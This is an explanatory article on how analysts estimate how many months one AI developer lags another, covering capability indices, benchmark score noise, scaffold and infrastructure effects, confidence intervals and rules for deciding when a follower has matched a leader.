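# How match rules, score noise and infrequent releases affect estimates of the lag between AI developers

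## What a time-to-match estimate is and how it is calculated

A time-to-match estimate measures how many months one artificial intelligence (AI) developer is behind another. The leader releases a model that reaches some level of performance, and the follower later releases one that reaches the same level. The time between the two releases is the lag. The leader and the follower can each be a single company or a group of companies. Analysts most often compare American developers with Chinese ones, or closed models with open-weight models. A closed (or proprietary) model stays under its developer's control, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it.

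Several organisations and individuals publish such lags, and most of the figures fall between two and eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's work on the subject, gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on a fit to data on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at release.

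People use time-to-match estimates to predict when future events will happen. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to turn software flaws into working attacks. If open-weight models lag by four months, anyone can download that ability in May. A seven-month lag would move the date to August and give the people repairing the flaws three more months. Downloading matters because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machine. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also points out that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

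The example resembles a real case. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had produced working exploits for roughly $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that the model matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

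How long a closed model stays ahead presumably also affects how long its developer can charge a premium for it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that lifted Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion.

### Putting models on one scale

Lag estimates start from benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it solves. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models approach full marks and the test can no longer tell them apart. Very hard tests can't tell weak models apart. GPT-2 and its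 predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. This is a serious problem for estimating lag, since on a saturated test the follower seems to catch up when the test has only run out of questions that the leader alone can answer.

The usual remedy is a composite index, one capability score estimated from many benchmarks. Many of the published lags are based on two such indices, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the index that CAISI computes for its own evaluations. Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. A question that only strong students answer correctly must be hard, and a student who answers hard questions correctly must be strong. Each estimate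 depends on the other, but when enough students have attempted the same questions, one set of abilities and difficulties fits the results better than the others.

CAISI treats models as the students and individual tasks as the questions. In its version, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. That chance approaches 100% as the model's capability rises further above the difficulty, and zero as it falls further below. CAISI then scales the scores so that a 400-point gap corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time.

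The ECI uses each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its result on each task, and gives every benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* writes the expected score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. With a steep slope, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The method treats those two scores as evidence of the same capability, which lets it combine results that would not make sense to average.

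It also works when some results are missing. Ho and colleagues fitted an early version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. Estimates are still less precise when there is little data. NIST, the standards institute that includes CAISI, gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval for cyber capability than it gave other models because the estimate came from one benchmark of 41 tasks.

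The index scores used to estimate a lag have no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that a model's score can shift when new results enter the joint fit, even if nobody has retested that model. In the data that Epoch AI published with its October 2025 estimate, OpenAI's o3 was about six points below GPT-5. In the data published with its May 2026 estimate, the gap was under three points, although neither model had changed. New results probably explain part of the difference. The later table also pools a model's reasoning settings into one score, which may explain part of it too.

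The second is that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Ho and colleagues say that capability is not one-dimensional and that they treated it as such for simplicity. Their fit predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, but its errors follow a pattern. Claude models tend to score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several score lower than predicted on a multimodal one, while Gemini models score higher than predicted on the multimodal benchmark. A follower can therefore be three months behind on the index but much further behind in the skill a reader cares about.

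### The subtraction

Once scores are on one scale, each group's frontier can be drawn as a line over time showing the best score that any of its released models has reached so far. The line rises only on the day of a record release, one that beats every earlier model of the group, and stays flat until the next. The distance between the leader's and follower's frontiers can be measured in two ways. The time gap is the horizontal distance, in days or months, at one level of performance. The score gap is the vertical distance, in points, on one date.

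In a made-up example, the leader releases a model that scores 50 on a benchmark on 1 January and one that scores 60 on 1 May. On 1 July, the follower releases a model that scores 55. The time gap is the number of days between the leader's first model to score at least 55 and the follower's model. The leader's January model scored too low, so the gap runs from 1 May to 1 July, which is 61 days. The score gap on 1 July is 60 − 55 = 5 points.

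yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the same rule as a formula. For a follower's model with score S and release date D,

gap = D − T,

where T is the earliest date on which any of the leader's models had a score of at least S. In that analysis, with data from June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index and matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, stood at 60. So a time gap of 3.4 months went with a score gap of nine points, and neither number can be read off from the other.

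The time gap computed this way depends only on the order of the scores. If the scale in the made-up case is changed so that 55 becomes 70 and 60 becomes 90, the score gap grows from 5 points to 20, but the time gap is still 61 days. This is an advantage of measuring the gap in time when an index has arbitrary units and its values change with each refit. A refit that changes which model scores higher can still change the time gap.

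Statisticians used the horizontal measure, which they call time distance, long before anyone applied it to AI models. In *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, a working paper for the OECD, Sicherl (2011) measures the time between two series reaching the same level, and argues that a full account of disparity needs both this and the usual vertical comparison. For example, a country whose income per head is 10% below its neighbour's is about five years behind if both grow at 2% a year, but about one year behind if both grow at 10%. Granger and Jeon (2003) brought time distance into forecasting in *A time-distance criterion for evaluating forecasting models* and applied it to inflation the same year in *Comparing forecasts of inflation using time distance*.

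### Five choices inside the subtraction

The 61-day estimate depends on five decisions, listed here in the order an analyst makes them.

1. Which scores to use. A developer can pick benchmarks on which its model does well, and even a neutral tester gets somewhat different scores when it runs the same test twice. DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 level with American models about two months old, against the eight months that CAISI found with its own set of tests.

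2. Which match rule to apply, meaning the test that decides whether the follower has caught up. The made-up case asked for a leader's score of at least 55. An analyst who allows for chance error might decide that 60 and 55 are too close to call. On 1 July the leader then has no model that is clearly better, and the lag is zero. The effect on real figures is also large: the four-month average that Epoch AI reported in May 2026 would have been six months under a stricter rule.

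3. Which dates to subtract. The calculation above starts from the follower's model and looks back. It is just as reasonable to start from the leader's January model and ask how long the follower took to reach 50. If the follower had nothing that good before July, the answer is 181 days. The leader's score of 60 is still an unmatched level on 1 July, and all anyone can say about it is that the lag will be more than 61 days.

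4. What to do between releases. If neither side releases anything in July, is the lag on 1 August still 61 days, or has it grown to 92? Some analysts avoid the staircase altogether and draw a line through the leader's scores. A straight line from 50 on 1 January to 60 on 1 May crosses 55 on 2 March, which makes the lag 121 days. This method gives up the advantage of depending on order alone, because the crossing date changes whenever someone rescales the index.

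5. What interval to report. The follower's 55 is an estimate, so the lag needs a range around it, and the range behaves oddly. Any score above 50 and up to 60 gives the same 61 days. At 49 the lag is at least 181 days, and at 61 the follower is in front. An error of six points in the score can thus leave the lag exactly where it was, triple it or abolish it, and "61 days, plus or minus 30" would describe none of those outcomes.

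## How much a benchmark score changes when the test is repeated

Before anyone compares two scores, it helps to know how much each of them would have changed if the tester had run the test again. Four things can change a score:

- The benchmark has a limited number of tasks, and a different selection would have suited some models better.
- A model answers the same question differently from one attempt to the next.
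- The computers that run the test may slow down, run out of memory or fail.
- The tester chooses a setup: the prompt, the tools, how hard the model may reason, and how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) it may use.

Standard formulas for the uncertainty in a score account for the choice of tasks and the randomness in the answers, but not for errors caused by the computers or the setup, because a second run on the same machines with the same prompt repeats those errors.

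### The limited set of tasks

Suppose a model would solve a share p of all the tasks that its benchmark might have included. If the benchmark contains n of them, picked at random, the standard error of the model's score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. The range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is a 95% confidence interval, so about 95% of ranges built this way contain the true value. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks.

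CAISI reported a standard error for each score in its July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2. The table shows the results for four of the models, in percent.

| Benchmark | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 41 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | – | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (cyber) | 285 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
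| PortBench (software) | – | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 489 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience (science) | – | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | – | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 30 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
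| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 55 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 96.4 ± 1.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 58 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 |

SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real software projects. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on 489 tasks, which gives a standard error of √(0.753 × 0.247 / 489) = 0.0195, matching the published 2.0 points. The 95% interval is nearly eight points wide, from about 71.5% to 79.1%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the formula also gives 2.0 points, but the published standard error is 2.8. The formula would give 2.8 with about 250 tasks, so CAISI may have run the model on only half of the benchmark.

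In PortBench, models rewrite a program in another programming language and get partial marks for the share of hidden tests the new program passes. The standard error of a model's average score is the standard deviation of its task scores divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks.

These formulas are much older than language models, but AI developers seldom used them. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) complained that the industry put the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead was statistically significant. Miller proposed treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population and printing a standard error under every score.

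Whether the choice of tasks counts as a source of error depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all questions of that kind. If a model solved the same 368 of 489 tasks on every attempt, its benchmark accuracy would be 75.3% with no error, but its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain by two percentage points. A lag estimate is a claim about capability, so generalized accuracy is usually the relevant quantity.

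NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It advises evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating and what they assume. It also recommends the generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method similar to item response theory. In tests with 22 AI models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions.

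The simple formula also assumes that tasks are independent, and often they aren't. SWE-Bench Verified takes all its tasks from 12 software repositories, and a model that knows one repository well will do well on many tasks at once. If ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source, and each source supplies m tasks, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

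1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a ρ of about 0.74 in GSM-Symbolic, a test made of school mathematics problems with changed names and numbers. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

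For SWE-Bench Verified, the typical ρ was only 0.034. But 12 repositories supply an average of about 41 tasks each, so the variance still grows by a factor of about 2.4. If the claim is about software projects in general, this raises GLM-5.2's error from two points to three. The repositories also vary widely in size, which increases the error further.

ExploitBench probably has the same problem. Its published errors are around one point, even though it covers only 41 software flaws. CAISI checks up to 16 stages of an attack on each flaw, so three runs give up to about 2,000 results, and the published errors are about right if those results are independent. But a model that can't trigger a flaw will fail the later stages too, so the stages are far from independent and the true error is probably larger than one point.

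### Randomness in the model's answers

A single run mixes two kinds of chance, the choice of tasks and the luck of each attempt. Miller separates them. If every task is run K times, the standard error is

SE = √((V + W/K)/n),

where V is the variance between tasks in the model's chance of success and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More runs shrink W/K but leave V alone. If the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. On 489 tasks the error is then 2.3 points with one run, 1.6 with four, and 1.3 with an unlimited number.

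To use this formula, the tester first averages the attempts at each task. Counting every attempt as a separate task makes the error look too small. CAISI may have done this on its mathematics benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% on the 55 problems of PUMaC, for which the simple formula gives an error of 2.8 points. The published error is 1.4, which matches the formula's result for 220 answers, or four per problem. If GLM-5.2 fails the same few problems each time, the true error for mathematics problems of this kind is close to 2.8.

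Randomness matters most on agent benchmarks, where a model works through many steps, running commands and reading the results. The largest study, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results). It also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. It ran each of the 12 resulting configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all.

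The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores any steadier. It should make a model pick the most likely token every time, but rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences.

Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. Small differences grow because every later step builds on the earlier ones. In one case, two runs of the same model produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one run searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

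The simple standard error already includes this run-to-run noise, so adding the two would count it twice. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs and a simple standard error of 2.1 points. The variance between runs (1.5² = 2.25) is therefore about half of the total (2.1² = 4.41). The other half comes from the choice of tasks, so unlimited runs would only cut the error from 2.1 points to 1.5.

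The models in that study are much weaker than the ones in most lag estimates, but some stronger models have also been tested repeatedly. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, on 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Most of these changes cancelled out, and the overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a scale of 100. The score on a single task is much less stable. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes a task on which one model scored zero in one run and 0.679 out of 1 in another, although the software started from the same state each time.

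The leader's scores may also vary more or less between runs than the follower's. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of visual counting, ran every model three times in each condition before making any comparison. The pooled standard deviation was 0.70 points, so two single runs had to differ by about 1.96 × √2 × 0.70, or 1.9 points, to count as different. Scores varied most for the open-weight Kimi K3 in every condition, and least for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra. If that pattern held on other benchmarks, the follower would need more runs than the leader for an equally precise score, but this is a single test.

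### The error of a difference

A lag depends on the difference between two scores, and the difference has its own standard error. If two models took separate tests, it is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²).

On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8 ± 5.4. The difference is 2.1 points, with a standard error of √(4.5² + 5.4²), or 7.0. The 95% interval runs from a 16-point lead for DeepSeek to a 12-point lead for GLM-5.2, so these scores don't show which model is better. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 by 19 points, more than three standard errors.

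When both models attempt the same tasks, the error is usually smaller. Suppose that a benchmark happens to contain an unusual number of hard tasks. Both scores fall, but the difference between them hardly changes. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by subtracting the two models' results task by task before averaging. Miller gives the error as

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r·SE(A)·SE(B)),

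where r is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks. With no correlation it is the same as the unpaired formula. With r = 0.5, the error on PortBench falls from 7.0 to 5.0 points. With r = 0.9 it would be 2.4, which is still more than the 2.1-point difference.

Pairing requires no extra testing when the tester has the results for each task, but it can't be done from total scores alone. The paired bootstrap, one of the match rules, is based on the same idea.

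### The computing environment

The power of the computer an agent works on affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The engineers kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and changed only the computing resources, using six settings. The score was six points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest setting, which shut down a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended allowance.

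This happened for two reasons. Under the strictest setting, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, often after a brief spike in memory use. Tripling the resource allowance cut these errors to 2.1% without a significant change in the score, since most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra resources made the test easier, and the score rose by almost four points as agents began to install large software packages and run heavy test programs. The choice of limit also helps some models more than others. On one task, some models start by installing a full set of data science tools, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and can pass under a tight or a loose limit.

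On SWE-Bench, giving agents five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points on agent benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations. Its engineers also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but did not measure the effect.

Lag estimates are especially prone to this kind of error because they compare a new model with one that may be many months older. If nobody has retested the older model, the two scores may come from different versions of the benchmark. In May 2026, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks. The biggest gains came on tasks that models had been failing because of outdated software, insufficient resources or misleading instructions. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* shows that the score of Claude Opus 4.6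 in Anthropic's Claude Code tool rose by 12.1 points between the two versions. An analyst who compared a follower's score on the new version with Opus 4.6's score on the old one would mistake repairs to the test for progress by the follower. The maintainers now require new runs after any change to the agent's environment. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gives every task eight hours, so that the best models rarely run out of time.

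Repeating a test does not correct some faults. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when testing o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. The missing tasks are 4.6% of the benchmark, so the full score could differ by a few points if they were unusually hard or easy. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. A standard error measures how precisely a test estimates a score, and faulty tasks would not make it larger.

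### Prompts, tools and token budgets

CAISI ran its mathematics benchmarks with a prompt recommended by Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. The prompt asks for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. The published standard errors for GLM-5.2 on these benchmarks are between 0.8 and 1.4 points, so removing the prompt lowered scores by several times the standard error. A change of that size could also reverse the order of two models. On SMT 2025, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.7%. If the prompt raised only GLM-5.2's score, GLM-5.2 would have scored 93% or less without it, below Claude Opus 4.8.

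The scaffold can affect the score even more. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other, a difference of almost 29 points. The standard deviation between identical runs was no more than 1.5 points.

Changing the scaffold can change which model leads. On the leaderboard that Snorkel AI hosts, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 73.9% with a neutral scaffold called Terminus 2, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, scores 66.1%. With each developer's own coding tool, Gemini 3 Pro scores 65.8% and Opus 4.7 scores 68.9%. Opus 4.7's three-point lead with the developers' own tools is within the error, but Gemini 3 Pro's eight-point lead with Terminus 2 is harder to attribute to chance. Going by these raw scores, Anthropic's newer model has either matched Google's older one or is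 still well behind it, depending on the scaffold.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much of this problem a longer test could solve. They analysed about 30,000 attempts on nine agent benchmarks, and checked the results on a second collection. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models:

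R = M / (M + T/n + S/k + E/(nk)).

M is the variance of the lasting differences. T measures how much the models' relative strengths change from task to task, and S measures how much they change from scaffold to scaffold. E is the remaining variance, n is the number of tasks, and k is the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/n and E/(nk) but doesn't change S/k.

When the researchers treated each combination of model and scaffold as one system, R was between 0.935 and 0.994. For the models themselves, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. Unlimited tasks would have raised these figures by less than 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, R would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds, but the limit on how much extra tasks can raise R follows from the formula.

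CAISI used the same basic scaffold for most of its agent tests, but adjusted it for ExploitBench to match the public version. It limited models to 500,000 tokens on SWE-Bench Verified and a million on PortBench, counting input tokens at a reduced rate. Using the same setup makes the models comparable with one another, but the results may not hold when a model runs with its developer's own tools. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in the prompt, scaffold and token budget. It would therefore be unwise to compare a leader's score from CAISI with a score that a follower reported for its own model.

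### Small benchmarks and scores near 100%

GPT-5.5 answered every problem on OTIS-AIME 2025 correctly, and the table gives its score as 100.0 ± 0.0. The formula gives a margin of zero because p(1 − p) is zero when p is 1, but 30 problems are not enough to determine a model's ability with certainty.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the standard interval on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Miller based that interval on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Miller thought more elaborate methods were unnecessary in most cases, but Bowyer and colleagues reply that many new benchmarks are too small for the theorem to apply well. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true ability they knew, and counted how often each kind of interval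 contained that true ability. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time, and it did much worse on shorter tests. Resampling the questions with an ordinary bootstrap was no better.

They recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, contains the true values of p that would make the observed score unsurprising. For 30 correct answers out of 30, it runs from 88.6% to 100%. The Bayesian interval is calculated by assuming every value of p is equally likely and then updating on the results. For the same score, it runs from 88.8% to 99.9%.

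Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard interval works when there are enough questions. But they argue that nobody knows in advance how many are enough, and that the alternatives take one line of code and do no worse on large tests. To check whether their Bayesian intervals depend too much on the starting assumption, they simulated models that were mostly strong or mostly weak. The Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones.

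The standard confidence interval is unreliable on small benchmarks, but this matters less for lag estimates than it may seem. For GLM-5.2 on SWE-Bench Verified, the standard interval is 71.5% to 79.1% and the Wilson interval is 71.3% to 78.9%. The two differ badly only on short, nearly saturated tests, which are of little use for estimating a lag. A "± 0.0" on a perfect score should not be taken literally, since it would mean that a follower scoring 99% had definitely not caught up.

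### How many tasks and runs a 2-point difference needs

Suppose that one model really is two points better than another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the models are equal. If they only want to know which model is better on the tasks in the benchmark, the number of runs each model needs is

runs = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²,

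where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference. With the median σ of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found, a 2-point difference takes nine runs per model. With their lowest and highest values, it takes two and 13. A 1-point difference takes 36 runs at the median.

Noisier tests need many more runs to detect a gap between scores. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which compares methods for improving agents automatically, calculates that Terminal-Bench 2.1 needs 23 runs per method to detect a gap of 3.4 points and 181 to detect a gap of 1.2. By the same formula, a 2-point gap would take about 65. Each run in the paper improved an agent from scratch and then tested it, so repeated tests of an unchanged model should vary less.

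A claim about tasks in general needs more tasks as well as more runs. Miller gives the number of tasks for a paired comparison as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + W(A)/K + W(B)/K) / δ².

D is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the models, W(A) and W(B) are the variances between attempts for each model, K is the number of runs per task, and δ is the difference as a fraction, here 0.02. The table assumes that difficulty is spread evenly and that the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, so D is 1/12. Miller's example uses 1/9, apparently because of an arithmetic error, and therefore gives 969 as the number of tasks needed to detect a 3-point difference, when about 730 would be enough.

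| Runs per task for each model | Tasks needed to detect 2 points | Smallest difference detectable on 489 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 8,200 | 8.2 points |
| 4 | about 3,300 | 5.2 points |
| 10 | about 2,300 | 4.3 points |
| Unlimited | about 1,600 | 3.7 points |

Comparing strong models takes fewer tasks, because results vary less near the top of the scale. If both models solve about 90% of tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5, one run of each model on roughly 1,800 tasks would be enough. That is still more than three times the size of SWE-Bench Verified.

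Few agent benchmarks are that large, so the practical way to get more tasks is to combine benchmarks. CAISI fitted its overall index to 15 of them. Combining benchmarks helps even when the total number of tasks stays the same, because a model's unusual strength on one benchmark then has less effect on the result. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

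## Three rules for deciding that one model has matched another

A second run of the same test can move a score by several points, so an analyst has to decide how close the follower must come before it counts as having caught up. Let L be the leader's score, F the follower's score, and SE the standard error of the difference between them. There are three main match rules:

- The exact rule requires a score at least as high as the leader's: F ≥ L.
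- The margin rule allows a fixed shortfall of m points: F ≥ L − m.
- The significance rule only requires that the leader is not clearly better: L − F ≤ 1.645 × SE. With the factor 1.645, a follower that is truly level fails by chance 5% of the time.

Any of these rules can miss a real match, which makes the lag too long because it is then measured to the follower's next release or later. A rule can also pass a follower that is still behind, which makes the lag too short. The table shows how often each mistake would happen in a made-up case where chance errors follow a bell curve and the margin is two points.

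| Rule | Level follower fails (SE = 2) | Follower 4 points behind passes (SE = 2) | Level follower fails (SE = 4) | Follower 4 points behind passes (SE = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 50% | 2% | 50% | 16% |
| Margin of 2 points | 16% | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| Significance | 5% | 36% | 5% | 74% |

The exact rule rarely passes a follower that is well behind, but it passes one that is equally good only about half the time. Better testing doesn't fix this, because one of two equal models will almost always score slightly higher. Small changes in scores can therefore change the result, as they did for Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, it scored 128.05 on the ECI, just below the 128.42 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the refitted scores from May 2026, it scored 129.05 and GPT-4o scored 128.91. Under the exact rule, this reduces Llama's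 lag at release from at least 71 days to 33, because the first closed model ahead of it is now Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024.

The margin rule misses fewer real matches, but by design it also accepts followers that are up to m points worse. The significance rule has a margin too, though it isn't chosen directly. That margin is 1.645 standard errors, so it doubles when the noise doubles.

### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

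A popular shortcut is to check whether the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, and to call the models level if they do. This is much more lenient than a real test. Suppose both scores have a standard error of e. Their 95% intervals overlap until the difference between the scores exceeds

1.96 × (e + e) = 3.92e.

A test of the difference at the same level only requires

1.96 × √(e² + e²) = 2.77e.

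A difference of 3e is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. The shortcut adds the two errors, as if both scores were always wrong by the full amount in opposite directions.

In CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Verified with a standard error of 1.5 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% with a standard error of 1.8. Their 95% intervals, 84.2% to 90.0% and 77.5% to 84.5%, overlap slightly. But the difference of 6.1 points is 2.6 times its standard error, and two equally good models would show a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

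On a composite index, the shortcut can give clearly wrong results. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 144.2 to 154.3, and the interval for GPT-5.4 from 153.4 to 164.0. Because the intervals overlap, an analyst using the shortcut would call the two models level, even though GPT-5.4 scored almost nine points higher and came out nearly eleven months later.

### Margins near the top of a benchmark

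A margin of two percentage points sounds like the same allowance everywhere, but it isn't. The reason is the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use to connect capability with benchmark scores. If p is the score, C is capability and α is the benchmark's slope, then

dp/dC = α × p × (1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% but less than 0.05 at 95%, so a large gain in capability barely raises the score near the top. The table shows how many ECI points a two-point shortfall in score represents on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, the value for WeirdML.

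| Leader's score | Follower's score | Difference in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 1.0 ECI points |
| 80% | 78% | 1.5 ECI points |
| 95% | 93% | 4.5 ECI points |
| 99% | 97% | 14.0 ECI points |

OpenAI released o1-preview and GPT-5 eleven months apart, and the two models are fourteen points apart. An analyst who allows a two-point margin on a nearly saturated benchmark could still treat them as equal. This problem may start well below 100%, since Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can prevent scores from reaching that level.

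Chance error grows in the same way when an analyst infers capability from a score. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* estimates this error with a toy model, which it presents with great caution. In that model, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. For its indices of particular skills, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two relevant benchmarks, because the estimates would otherwise be too noisy.

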